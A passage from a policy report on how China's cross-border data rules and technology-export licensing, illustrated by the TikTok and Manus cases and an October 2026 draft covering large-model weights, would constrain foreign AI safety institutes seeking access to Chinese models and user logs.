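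CAC reads the business exemptions narrowly. Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out* gives CAC's example of a hotel booking. Under the contract exemption, a company may send a guest's details abroad to reserve a room in a foreign hotel, but not to process a booking within China only because its servers are abroad. The exemption would not help a tester, because a chatbot can answer its users without a foreign institute reading their conversations.

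If a free-trade zone has published a "negative list" of data that need an export procedure, companies in the zone can also export any data not on the list without one. According to Cory, zones had issued lists for 17 industries by June 2025, and CAC had confirmed that one zone can rely on another's list. The lists must still follow the national system for grading data, so a company cannot avoid the controls on important data by moving to a zone.

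### Applying for a security assessment

The 2022 measures still govern the assessment procedure, except for the thresholds and the period of validity. The developer first does its own risk assessment of the transfer, then sends the report to CAC's provincial office with an application and the proposed contract with the recipient.

The provincial office has five working days to check that the papers are complete. CAC then has seven working days to decide whether to accept the case, and normally another 45 to complete the assessment. It can extend the assessment if the case is complicated or material is missing. Without an extension, the three stages can take up to 57 working days, or more than eleven weeks. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, so an assessment that began at launch would almost certainly have finished too late to affect the release.

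CAC examines whether the transfer is lawful, proper and necessary, how much data it involves, and what could happen to the data abroad. Article 8 of the measures, as translated in DigiChina's *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022), also requires CAC to consider the data-protection laws and cybersecurity environment of the recipient's country. It could therefore examine which other agencies in Britain or the United States might obtain the data from a safety institute. Chinese law has a separate blocking rule for demands from foreign courts and enforcement agencies.

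DLA Piper's *China CAC publishes official Q&As for cross-border data transfer regulation* (2025) explains that a transfer counts as necessary only if the data relate directly to its purpose and are the minimum needed, the recipient keeps them only as long as the purpose requires, and the effect on the people concerned is minimal. An institute that asked for "all safety logs from 2026" would struggle to meet these conditions. It would have a better chance if it asked for one month of refused requests about pathogens and explained why it needed the users' exact words.

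The contract must state where the institute will store the data, for how long, and what it will do with the data afterwards. It must also restrict sharing the data with others, so the British institute could not simply give the conversations to its American counterpart for a joint test. If the institute later wanted to use the data for something else, such as training a misuse detector, the developer might have to apply again.

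A successful assessment now lasts three years. Hunton's *China Publishes Official Q&A on Administrative Policies for Cross-Border Data Transfers* sets out the conditions for a three-year extension, which CAC restated in July 2026. Among other things, the parties, purpose and scope must stay the same, and the expected volume may not grow by more than 20%. A developer that fails the assessment has 15 working days to ask CAC to reconsider, and CAC's second decision is final.

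### Using a contract or a certificate

Below the assessment thresholds, the developer can choose between the other two routes. With a standard contract, it signs CAC's terms with the institute and files the contract with the authorities. This route suits a single test with one institute.

Certification became fully available on 1 January 2026, when measures that CAC and the market regulator issued in October 2025 took effect. A certificate covers repeated transfers for three years. It could suit a developer that expects to send safety logs to a foreign institute every few months, although Mondaq mainly describes its use by companies that send data to their own affiliates abroad.

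According to MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026), a developer that sends personal information abroad under a contract or certificate must still apply for a security assessment if it exceeds the assessment thresholds later in the year, and the assessment also covers the information it has already sent.

### Notice and consent

Under Articles 30 and 39 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a developer that is exempt from all three routes must still tell its users who will receive their information abroad, for what purpose, what kinds of data it will send and how they can exercise their rights. It must also obtain their separate consent for the export, for instance through a pop-up window or signed form. A general clause in the terms of service is not enough. For sensitive information, the developer must also explain why the transfer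 is necessary and how it could affect the person.

The developer doesn't need consent if it can rely on certain other legal grounds in Article 13, but it must still give notice. One of those grounds covers reasonable use of information that is already public. This could help with training samples from web pages, although the developer would have to work out how to notify the people named in them.

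Since 15 July 2026, an additional rule has applied to companion chatbots, which simulate a personality to provide emotional company. 周 and 李 (2026) report in *Recent Developments in China's AI Data Security Rules* that providers of these chatbots may not share user conversations with any third party, in China or abroad, without the user's consent.

Asking users for consent can bias the sample of conversations a tester receives. People who have tried to obtain malware or a poison recipe from a chatbot are unlikely to agree to let a foreign government institute read their conversations, so the remaining sample would make users look more harmless than they are. The developer can report how many people refused, but the tester cannot tell from that number what they were asking for.

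### Prompts and logs that come from abroad

Article 4 of the 2024 provisions exempts personal information that a company collects abroad, processes in China and then sends abroad again, as long as it adds no personal information or important data from China during processing. This covers most exchanges between a foreign tester and a model on servers in China, because the tester writes the prompts abroad and the model processes them in China and sends back the answers. If the prompts and answers contain no personal information or important data, the tester does not need this exemption.

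A developer might fail to meet the condition if the model answered with private details about someone in China that it had memorised in training, because an official could say that the developer had added domestic personal information to the foreign prompt. The provisions do not mention this case. *数据跨境双轨制下个人信息出境监管豁免制度的适用与完善* (Liu, 2024), an article by a researcher at the China Law Society, lists the reasonable limits of the transit exemption among the open questions about the new rules.

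The same exemption makes foreign users' conversations much easier to obtain than Chinese users'. A developer with customers in Singapore could process their chats in China and send them to a tester without using a Chinese export route, although Singapore's privacy law would still apply. The tester could learn from these logs how the model deals with English-speaking users, for example, but would learn little about misuse in Chinese. A model can behave differently in Chinese, as CAISI found when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking for political narratives.

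### An example with 150,000 users

Suppose an institute asks a Chinese developer for one conversation from each of 150,000 users in China, and 12,000 of those conversations contain health details. The developer does not operate critical infrastructure, has found no important data in the chats and has exported no other personal information that year.

The 138,000 conversations without health details would need only a standard contract or certification. But the 12,000 people with health details exceed the limit of 10,000 for sensitive information, so the developer must apply for a CAC security assessment. The institute can avoid this requirement by changing its request.

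| Version of the request | People with health details | Other people | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150,000 users | 12,000 | 138,000 | Security assessment |
| Random sample of 100,000 | About 8,000 | About 92,000 | Standard contract or certification |
| Random sample of 15,000 | About 1,200 | About 13,800 | Standard contract or certification |
| 90,000 users without health details | 0 | 90,000 | Exempt from all three routes |
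| Fully anonymized conversations | None identifiable | None identifiable | No personal-information procedure |
| Synthetic conversations | No real people | No real people | No personal-information procedure |

A random sample of 100,000 would avoid the assessment at little cost to the test. Suppose that one user in 20,000 gets the model to give real help with a serious attack. The chance that a sample of *n* conversations contains no such case is

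P(none) = (1 − 1/20,000)ⁿ.

The chance of missing the behaviour altogether is less than 1% with a sample of 100,000 conversations and about 47% with 15,000. Both samples need the same procedure, and the institute gains little legally by choosing the smaller one, although it would be easier to justify as the minimum needed.

If the institute asked for the other 50,000 users' data later in the same year, that would add about 4,000 people with health details, bringing the total to 12,000. The developer would then need an assessment, which would also cover the first 100,000 users.

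If the developer left out every health conversation, it could send 90,000 others with only notice, consent and its own privacy assessment. The institute could still study cyber misuse, but not whether the model gives dangerous medical advice or how it treats people who mention an illness or a mental-health crisis. The developer's software would also have to find health details reliably, because one missed mention of a diagnosis would put sensitive information into the transfer, and the developer would then need a contract or certificate.

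Anonymized data falls outside the Personal Information Protection Law, but only if it is impossible to identify the person or restore the original information. Replacing names with codes does not meet this standard if the developer keeps the key. Details mentioned in a conversation, such as a rare disease, a job and a home town, may together identify someone. To remove that risk, the developer might have to delete much of what made the conversation worth studying. It would also have to break the links between one user's conversations, which would hide an attacker who spreads a harmful request over several days.

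Software generates synthetic conversations to resemble real ones. Thibaut (2026), in *Balancing openness and control*, recommends synthetic data to foreign health companies as one way to work within China's rules. A tester could use synthetic conversations to check whether its analysis software runs, or to study common types of request. They are much weaker evidence of rare misuse, because the generator may never reproduce it. The tester also has to trust the developer's account of how it made the conversations, and the developer must make sure that the generator has not copied real ones.

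Anonymized or synthetic data may still count as important data. An unpatched flaw in critical infrastructure, for example, remains sensitive after the developer removes the name of the user who found it.

### Approvals, refusals and penalties

By March 2025 CAC had completed 298 security assessments. Of these, 44 involved important data, and seven of the 44 (15.9%) failed. The 44 applications covered 509 items of important data, and CAC allowed 325 of them to leave China. The other 184 may have belonged to the seven failed applications, to applications that CAC approved only in part, or to both.

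These figures show that important data can leave China, but they don't reliably indicate how CAC would treat a safety test. They count only finished assessments and leave out companies that withdrew or never applied. The pace of assessments had also slowed. MLex's *China unveils important data security review pass rates in policy update* (2025) reports only 13 more than at the end of 2024. The higher thresholds may explain part of the slowdown, since fewer companies now need an assessment.

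The first transfer approved under the assessment system was for a cancer research collaboration, according to a January 2023 report by the Chinese business publication Caixin, which Thibaut cites. That sets a precedent for research, but a medical study with a shared scientific aim is easier to defend than a test in which a foreign government looks for faults in a Chinese product.

Penalties depend on which law the developer breaks. The Personal Information Protection Law ties its largest fines to the company's revenue. Under Article 46 of the Data Security Law, a company that unlawfully exports important data can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in a serious case. The amended Cybersecurity Law has the same maximum for severe violations, and Cory notes that responsible employees can be fined up to 1 million yuan. The amended law also allows lighter penalties, or none, for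 companies that correct minor violations quickly and cooperate.

Regulators have begun to use these powers. Mondaq's *China Cross-border Data Transfer* describes the case of Dior's Shanghai company, which sent customer data to Paris without a valid export route, adequate notice, separate consent or encryption. The authorities found this after a data breach in May 2025 and penalised the company that September. Mondaq also lists a 10 million yuan fine against the travel company Ctrip in 2026 as a sign of stricter enforcement. A leak at a foreign institute running safety tests could similarly lead Chinese regulators to examine all the developer's past data exports.

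Large developers may soon face closer supervision even without a leak. In August 2026 CAC published draft rules that would require companies handling personal information about more than 10 million people to set up a committee to oversee sensitive data and transfers abroad. At least two-thirds of the committee's members would have to come from outside the company.

### Has the 2024 relaxation made exports workable?

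Companies that export ordinary business data have good reasons to think the rules have eased. The 2024 provisions raised the main threshold for a security assessment from 100,000 people to 1 million and extended the validity of approvals from two years to three. Asia Growth Partners' *Cross-Border Data Flows Provisions* notes that lawyers widely see this as materially reducing the burden on companies. CAC has since published several sets of answers to practical questions, and regulators have added detail for particular industries. China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) reports that Shanghai expanded its negative-list system in May, which makes compliance easier for foreign-invested companies.

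Cory considers these changes neither substantive nor commercially significant so far. Citing work by Sacks, Chen Zeng and Webster, he notes that a large company can easily exceed the threshold of 1 million people in a country with 1.09 billion internet users. He also objects to Article 2 of the provisions, which requires companies to identify important data themselves but exempts them from applying for an assessment unless an authority has notified them. Thibaut likewise calls uncertainty a defining feature of the system, especially for large firms, and argues that China permits selected exchanges while the state keeps a veto.

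CAC's answers of May 2025 weaken the objection to Article 2 by clarifying when a company's duty to classify data begins and protecting the company from penalties until then, but an authority could still classify the data later. Public research bodies have also taken the uncertainty seriously. Thibaut cites a Reuters report from April 2025 that China's data rules had prompted a pause by major European research funders.

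Both sides are partly right about safety tests, depending on the material. User conversations are mostly subject to numerical thresholds, and an institute can design its request around those thresholds, as in the example above. Training data are harder because the developer would have to search a huge and varied collection for important data without a catalogue written for that kind of collection.

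That uncertainty hinders testing more than ordinary trade because a developer has less to gain from sending the data. A company that sends customer records to its foreign headquarters needs them there to run its business, so it will spend months on an application. A developer that sends training samples to a foreign safety institute takes on the legal work and the risk of a fine, and may receive only a report on its model's weaknesses in return. China's data-export rules allow some transfers but never require them, so the developer can refuse without breaking those rules.

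## How technology-export licensing works: the 2020 algorithm entries, TikTok and Manus

A developer that has cleared its data with CAC may still need MOFCOM's permission to hand over code, weights or know-how. Whether it needs permission depends on the Catalogue's wording and how officials choose to interpret it.

### The Catalogue's entries

The 2001 Catalogue revised a 1998 version, according to the American law firm White & Case. Much of the list has nothing to do with computing. The *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contains 23 prohibited entries and 109 restricted ones. The prohibited entries include the making of traditional xuan paper and the encryption used by China's BeiDou navigation satellites.

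Each entry has a code, a name and one or more "control points" that define what it covers. In the code 086501X, for example, 65 stands for software and information technology services, and the final X means restricted (prohibited entries have a J instead). Entry 086501X is named "information processing technology", which could describe almost any software, so its scope depends on its 18 control points.

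Technology can be exported without a sale. Article 2 of the regulations covers any transfer from inside China to abroad through trade, investment, or economic and technological cooperation. Han Kun's *Brief Analysis of China's Technology Export Management System* lists forms of transfer, including assigning or licensing a patent, passing on a technical secret and providing technical services. According to Clifford Chance, a British law firm, almost every transfer of technology out of mainland China must comply with the regulations. An unpaid joint safety test could count as technological cooperation.

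The regulations are less clear about whose technology they cover. Businesses have tended to assume that the rules apply when a Chinese company transfers technology to a foreign one. Han Kun points out that the text could also cover any technology developed in China, whoever owns it. On that reading, a foreign company would need a licence to send restricted technology home from its own laboratory in Shanghai.

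### The two-stage licence

To export a restricted technology, the developer applies to its province's commerce department before beginning substantive negotiations with the foreign party. That department and the province's science department have 30 working days to decide, based on factors including national security, trade policy and science policy. If they approve, the developer receives a letter of intent, valid for three years, and may then negotiate and sign a contract.

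The developer then submits the signed contract. The commerce department checks that it is genuine and has 15 working days to grant or refuse the licence. The contract takes effect on the day the department issues the licence. The two reviews can therefore take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations between them. If the main terms of the contract change, the developer must apply again.

This order suits a planned sale better than a safety test. The developer has to describe the technology before the talks, but testers and developers usually use the talks to work out which code or checkpoints the test needs. Companies face the same problem in mergers. Han Kun reports that they commonly agree on the deal first and then apply for a licence for the technology, but the firm could not say how regulators would treat this practice. An institute could describe its purpose in general terms at first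 and leave the technical details until the letter of intent arrives.

### What the 2020 revision added

On 28 August 2020 MOFCOM and the science ministry published 53 changes to the Catalogue. They removed four prohibited and five restricted entries, added 23 restricted entries and revised 21 existing ones.

Press reports often count the AI technologies among the 23 additions. White & Case places them among the 21 revisions, and CSET's translation of the 2020 text supports this. The ministries added five control points to the existing entry on information processing:

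- speech synthesis;
- AI interactive interfaces, including speech recognition, microphone arrays, voice activation and "interactive understanding";
- speech evaluation, such as automatic scoring of reading aloud;
- automated grading, including the recognition of printed and handwritten text;
- "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis".

These five lines cover specific technologies, although people often say the revision put "algorithms" in general under export control. The recommendation line covers only algorithms that choose what to show a particular user, and the other four cover speech, interfaces and grading. An image generator or a program that predicts protein structures would fall outside all five.

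The version now in force is narrower in some respects. Its lines on speech synthesis, AI interfaces and grading cover only specialized technology for Chinese and ethnic minority languages, and it no longer lists speech evaluation. The recommendation line is more detailed and now lists learning users' preferences, detecting those preferences in real time, modelling content, matching content to users, and the large-scale computing that supports these tasks.

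According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), the Catalogue has no specific entry for large language models, generative AI or AI agents. The firm adds that the recommendation entry does not neatly fit software that plans a task and uses tools to complete it. A Chinese disputes lawyer writing for the legal directory Chambers warns against saying that China controls all AI technology. The October 2026 draft would add entries for large models.

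Some older lines in the same entry could still apply to language models. One restricts technology for translating Chinese into foreign languages if it scores above 4.5 out of 5 on an assessment scale. Another covers the "core and key technologies" of computerized Chinese text systems. A strong bilingual language model arguably contains both. The wording would allow officials to read the lines this way, but Chinese developers have released many such models for public download, which suggests that officials do not. Steptoe, another American law firm, noted in 2020 that the Catalogue does not define "key technologies", which leaves officials some discretion.

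Two other groups of restricted technology matter for deep access. One includes methods for discovering software vulnerabilities and injecting malicious code, which could cover tools that a developer uses to test its model's cyber abilities. The other covers network systems and parallel processing for supercomputers that perform at least 97 trillion operations per second. A single modern AI chip can exceed that speed, but the entry does not define whether a cluster for training AI counts as a supercomputer.

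### Auditing a recommender system

The Catalogue's recommendation entry clearly affects one kind of AI test, the audit of a recommendation system. In *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for independent researchers to check whether the Chinese government manipulates what TikTok shows Americans. The Catalogue would restrict only some of the kinds of evidence that such an audit could use.

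| Evidence | What the auditor could learn | Does the recommendation line apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Videos shown to test accounts | Whether the app favours some content | No, because the auditor only uses the service |
| Records of what real users saw | How common the effect is | Probably not, but the data-export rules may apply |
| A description of the signals used for ranking | Which signals could cause the effect | Probably, if it explains how the system learns or matches preferences |
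| Ranking code, model and training method | Which part of the system causes the effect | Yes, if they come from China |

Suppose an auditor creates 1,000 accounts with the same age and location. The auditor plays videos critical of Beijing to the end on half of them and videos praising it on the other half, then records what the app shows each group next. If the first group soon stops seeing political videos and the second does not, the feed is probably biased. But the bias could come from a ranking rule, moderators removing videos, or the habits of other users. To separate these causes, the auditor would have to rerun the ranking system with one rule changed, which requires the code and the model.

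A foreign institute therefore does not need a licence to find out that a recommender behaves badly, but it may need one to find out why. If the company already keeps a copy of the system abroad, an auditor could examine that copy without moving anything out of China, though the company's contract with the Chinese owner might forbid the examination.

### TikTok, 2020–2026

The Catalogue changed two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app's American business within 90 days. Microsoft and Oracle were leading rival groups of bidders. The day after the Catalogue changed, the state news agency Xinhua published an interview with Cui Fan, a trade-law professor in Beijing, who said that the entries on AI interfaces and personalized recommendation might apply to ByteDance.

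Cui argued that ByteDance was already exporting technical services when it supplied core algorithms from China to its foreign branches. According to CGTN's *Planned TikTok deal entails China's approval under revised catalogue* (2020), he expected that any new owner of TikTok would need software code, or the right to use it, from inside China. He advised ByteDance to consider suspending substantive negotiations while it went through the approval procedure.

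CSET's translator thought Xinhua deliberately quoted an academic instead of an official to signal that Beijing might block the sale while leaving the leadership free to allow it. In September, MOFCOM itself confirmed that it could review such deals and told companies to consult their provincial commerce departments, Qu and Feng reported in the South China Morning Post.

The revision may not have been a response to Trump. MOFCOM said it had been collecting opinions on changes since July 2018, according to Caixin's *China Fights Back With Potential Spoiler for U.S. TikTok Takeover* (2020), and Han Kun called the revision a long-planned project. The consultation shows that some revision was coming anyway, but it does not explain why the ministries published it during the sale talks. The revision had the same effect on those talks whatever the motive.

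MOFCOM held this position for years. In March 2023, according to CGTN's *MOFCOM* (2023), a spokesperson said that selling TikTok would involve exporting technology and require a licence, and that China would firmly oppose a forced sale. The ministry repeated the approval requirement in April 2025, when the United States extended a new deadline for the sale. In September 2025, Chinese and US negotiators agreed on a framework in Madrid, according to The Straits Times' *A TikTok deal, finally*.

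The deal closed in January 2026. American and other investors took 80.1% of a joint venture for TikTok's US business, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. Korea JoongAng Daily's *TikTok seals deal for new U.S. joint venture to avoid ban* (2026) reports that the venture will keep the recommendation algorithm in Oracle's US cloud and retrain, test and update it on American users' data. ByteDance apparently still owns the underlying algorithm and licenses it to the venture. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the undisclosed licence terms might stop the venture from removing content controls that the Chinese government requires.

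Licensing a technology counts as exporting it, just as selling it does, so the Catalogue still applied to the arrangement. A White House official said that both governments had signed off, and Trump thanked Xi Jinping for approving the deal. Beijing made no statement when TikTok announced the deal, so it is unclear whether MOFCOM granted a formal licence and on what conditions. The public record does not show whether the Chinese approval or ByteDance's contract would allow an American institute to audit the algorithm in Oracle's cloud.

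The issue may return in Europe. In November 2026, Germany and Austria called for European owners to take over TikTok's EU business, and TikTok rejected the idea (Constantin, 2026, *Germany, Austria want TikTok under EU ownership*). New owners would also need a recommendation algorithm, and if ByteDance supplied it from China, the same export-licensing control would apply.

### Manus, 2025–2026

Beijing reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, a startup whose AI agent browses the web and writes reports. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, which Xiao Hong founded in 2022, built the early versions. A Singapore company, also called Butterfly Effect, later ran the product in other markets, and in mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. The press put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

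On 8 January 2026 MOFCOM said that it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus with other departments under the rules on export controls, technology exports and outbound investment. The Financial Times had reported that officials were asking whether the move of staff and technology to Singapore had needed an export licence. Cui Fan had called on his blog for such an investigation, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. The newsletter said at the time that China might decide not to penalize Manus, since the company seemed to have left the country completely.

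The National Development and Reform Commission instead blocked the deal on 27 April, using China's security review of foreign investment. In a one-sentence decision, it prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and told the parties to unwind the deal. This was the first time China had reversed a completed deal under these rules, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

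The commission gave no reasons, so outsiders can only infer why it chose investment review over export control. Morgan Lewis points to the lack of an entry for AI agents in the Catalogue. MOFCOM would therefore have had to show that Manus had exported some other listed technology. That could have been difficult, because developers had argued since the launch about whether Manus had important algorithms of its own or mainly combined other companies' models. The investment rules cover "important information technology" in general and do not require officials to name a controlled item.

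O'Melveny adds that export controls do not let regulators reverse a change of ownership. Even if MOFCOM had found an unlicensed export, Meta would still have owned Manus. Competition law would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published explanation. An investment-security decision requires no published reasons, and under Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law the parties cannot appeal it.

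Companies had often moved to Singapore to escape conflicting Chinese and American restrictions. The order shows that Chinese officials may disregard a foreign address if a product began in China, though the order's legal basis remains uncertain. Mint's *Meta preparing to unwind $2.5 billion Manus acquisition*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the authorities relied on Beijing Butterfly Effect still being a Chinese company, but Morgan Lewis describes the original Chinese company as dissolved. Chambers concludes that nobody can predict how strong a connection to China has to be.

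Beijing's ability to enforce its orders also varies by company. Morgan Lewis expects it to depend on what ties to China remain, such as the founders' families or the buyer's sales there. A firm with few such ties might be able to ignore an order. A tester may therefore need more than a Singapore subsidiary's consent if the subsidiary's engineers developed the model on the mainland.

Reports conflict on whether the founders were formally barred from leaving China. According to Mint, officials summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao in March and barred them from leaving during an investigation. Chambers stresses that The Wall Street Journal's March article described guidance to stay, not a formal exit ban. MOFCOM said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. The authorities have not confirmed any restriction, but even informal advice to stay could deter an engineer from discussing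 an unreleased model with a foreign government.

Unwinding the deal took months. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus told some users that it would delete data created since the acquisition. It resumed independent operations under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Meta reportedly also had to remove any transferred technology from its systems. Engineers will remember what they learned even after their company deletes the files, and so would staff at a safety institute who had studied a model's code.

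### Applying the cases to a safety test

Both disputes were about selling control of a business to American companies. A test by a safety institute should be easier to approve, because the institute would not own the model or compete with its developer, and it could agree to delete the material afterwards. But the recipient would be a foreign government, and Chinese officials may worry more about how a government would use the material than about how a commercial buyer would.

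The measure used against Manus would not apply to an ordinary test, because the institute makes no investment. Officials who wanted to stop a test would more likely rely on a listed technology, or on their power under Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law to temporarily restrict an unlisted one. They could also advise the developer against the test, and a developer that depends on the goodwill of several regulators might not ask for that advice in writing.

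The Catalogue's wording still matters. In the TikTok dispute, one entry on recommendation technology gave MOFCOM, for more than five years, a legal basis for demanding approval. In the Manus case, the lack of a suitable entry probably affected which law officials used, but it did not save the deal. A tester can therefore rely on the Catalogue to learn when a licence is necessary, but officials may still intervene in a test of unlisted technology.

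Companies routinely transfer unlisted technology under registered contracts without attracting attention from national leaders, so the TikTok and Manus disputes are a poor guide to ordinary transfers. A small research project on an old model might go through in the same way. An American or British request for an unreleased flagship model would be much closer to the two disputes. The developer should ask its provincial commerce department before detailed talks begin, as MOFCOM advised companies to do in 2020, although a favourable answer might not prevent another authority from objecting later.

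## The October 2026 draft on model weights and training technology

A developer that wants to show unreleased weights to a foreign tester currently has to judge whether an older Catalogue entry covers them. The draft in Announcement No. 48 would add entries specifically for large models, several with numerical thresholds. Jincheng Tongda & Neal count six prohibitions and 17 restrictions among the 23 AI technologies.

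### What applies already

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November 2026. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions as a proposal. The new entries ban nothing and require no licence until MOFCOM and the science ministry issue a final version, but the older entries still apply.

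Interim registration, however, has been compulsory since 16 October. It applies to all 40 technologies, including those that the draft would prohibit. A company must register on MOFCOM's online platform before it does any of the following:

- transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad;
- authorises someone abroad to use a listed technology held in China;
- lets a foreign party become the owner or actual controller of such a technology;
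- carries out any other export that MOFCOM has specifically told companies to register.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal cite licensing model weights as an example of authorised use abroad. A developer that lets a foreign institute run its weights would therefore probably have to register, even if the institute pays nothing and promises to delete the files. The duty to register also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. A developer that had agreed in September to send checkpoints in batches would have to register before sending the next batch.

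According to ChinaTalk, the registration form covers the recipient, the technology's code, the end user, the end use, the secrecy grade and any exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk says this last category may refer to open-source releases and code shared within a corporate group. An informal safety test might also fall into it. A company has to decide for itself whether its technology is on the list, and Akin warns that the range of activities it must register is still unsettled.

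In its question-and-answer text, MOFCOM describes registration, which is not a licence, as a way to learn what companies want to export and to guard against risks. The text gives no criteria for turning a company down. ChinaTalk found no precedent for registration in earlier revisions of the Catalogue and believes that Beijing is gathering data before deciding what to license.

State media say that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered, but ITHome's report does not name the models or the listed technologies involved. DeepSeek's registration is puzzling because ChinaTalk reports that none of DeepSeek's models reaches the draft's size threshold and that no released Chinese model is thought to reach the computing threshold. DeepSeek may have registered because of a high ranking, another entry on the list, or caution.

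The draft does not cover technology that is already public, so ChinaTalk expects some companies to release large models before the final version is issued. Foreign testers would then have more weights to download, but developers that rush may spend less time on their own safety checks.

### Models trained on core or important data

Besides banning the export of large models that provide services after training on core data, the draft would require a licence for those trained on important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions to the licence requirement. One applies if the important data are lawfully available to the public. The other applies if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the data used and the developer meets further conditions:

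- the data have not substantially improved the ability to develop core technologies in the field concerned;
- the developer has taken the necessary security measures;
- the model does not reproduce the important data in its outputs.

The 0.1% limit allows a large amount of text. If the ratio counts tokens, the training data for a 30-trillion-token model could include 30 billion tokens of important data, or about 300,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. But the developer would have to count the important data to show that the model is within the limit, and China has no catalogue of important data written for AI training sets.

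The condition on outputs is easier to test. A tester can give a model the opening of a document and check whether the model continues it word for word, which would suggest that the model memorised the text in training. An outsider could do this through a public API. If a foreign institute reported that it had got a model to reproduce a confidential list of flaws in a power grid, the developer could lose the exception. A careful developer would run the same test before relying on the exception, and might be less willing to help outsiders repeat it.

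Neither exception removes the controls on very large or highly ranked models. A developer could use almost no important data and still need a licence because its model has too many parameters.

### The three tests for large models

The entry most relevant to testers covers the "core technology" of the largest and most capable models, including weights, key checkpoints, underlying source code, architecture design, and methods for improving training or making the finished model run faster. These make up much of what an institute would request for deep access.

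A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it has reached a "global leading level", which a note to the draft defines as the global top ten.

Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) states that meeting any one of the entry's tests is enough, and ChinaTalk, Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal read the draft the same way. Press accounts can make the entry look narrower. Ding and Anderson, for example, mention only models deemed "world-leading".

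The difference matters for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. As its name indicates, the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. This design, called mixture of experts, divides a network into many parts and uses only a few at a time. The model meets the parameter test because all 2.4 trillion parameters count.

The usual estimate of the training computation C, in FLOP, counts only the active parameters:

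C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six consists of about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. To reach the draft's threshold, Alibaba would have needed

D = 10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14,

or about 175 trillion tokens. If the model's training used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate that ChinaTalk cites for the largest Chinese runs, Alibaba would have trained it on about 35 trillion tokens, a fifth of what the threshold requires. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would reach the threshold after only about 7 trillion.

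ChinaTalk considers the parameter test especially important for China because a test based on computation alone would miss Chinese developers' largest models. These developers are short of computing power and often use mixture of experts to save it. By October 2026 ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. It expects the next models from several other companies to exceed that size too.

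The parameter test is also the easiest for officials to check. To apply the computing test, they need the developer's token count and a rule on which computing to count. The formula above covers one main training run and leaves out later reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which can add a good deal of computing.

A developer could avoid the parameter test by reducing a model's total parameter count. A version of the Qwen model with 1.9 trillion total parameters and the same 95 billion active parameters would fall below the limit but need about as much computation to train. If it performed as well as the larger version, it might still be controlled because of its ranking.

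The draft would not cover weights that Alibaba has already published, but it would cover unpublished checkpoints and training code from the same model. Greenberg Traurig adds that the first release of a new model does not count as already public technology, so the developer would need permission before publishing it.

### How a ranking could bring a model under control

The note on the top ten refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations in China and abroad, and by large industry platforms. According to ChinaTalk, the note's criteria are overall performance, specialised abilities, global call volume (how much people use a model), safety performance, training efficiency "or others". The draft does not name a ranking body.

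In autumn 2026, the rankings of Chinese models depended heavily on which list was used. No Chinese model was in the overall top ten in mid-October on Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. But two were tenth in narrower categories, according to ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The November figures below come from ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The figures on use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, as reported in HK01's *DeepSeek新模型暴增801%登頂！OpenRouter榜單中國AI包辦全球前五*.

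| Ranking | Week in 2026 | Model | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, overall | 12–18 October | Kimi K3 | 16 |
| Arena, coding | 12–18 October | Kimi K3 | 10 |
| Arena, website design and coding | 12–18 October | Qwen 3.8 Max, 0902 version | 10 |
| Arena, website design and coding | 16–22 November | Qwen 3.8 Max, 0902 version | 20 |
| Arena, website design and coding | 16–22 November | Qwen4-Max | 9 |
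| OpenRouter, call volume | 19–25 October | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | 1 |

Heavy use could bring in models far from the frontier. Chinese models took the top five places on OpenRouter that week, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first. A version of the same model had ranked only 26th in Arena's coding ranking the week before. Its low price probably explains much of its popularity.

The cutoff between tenth and eleventh place can also be meaningless. In the October coding ranking, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was one point behind Kimi K3, and its score had a margin of error of 18 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a one-point lead means winning about 50.1% of direct comparisons. ITHome notes that differences within the margin of error count as ties, but a legal threshold needs a rule for ties.

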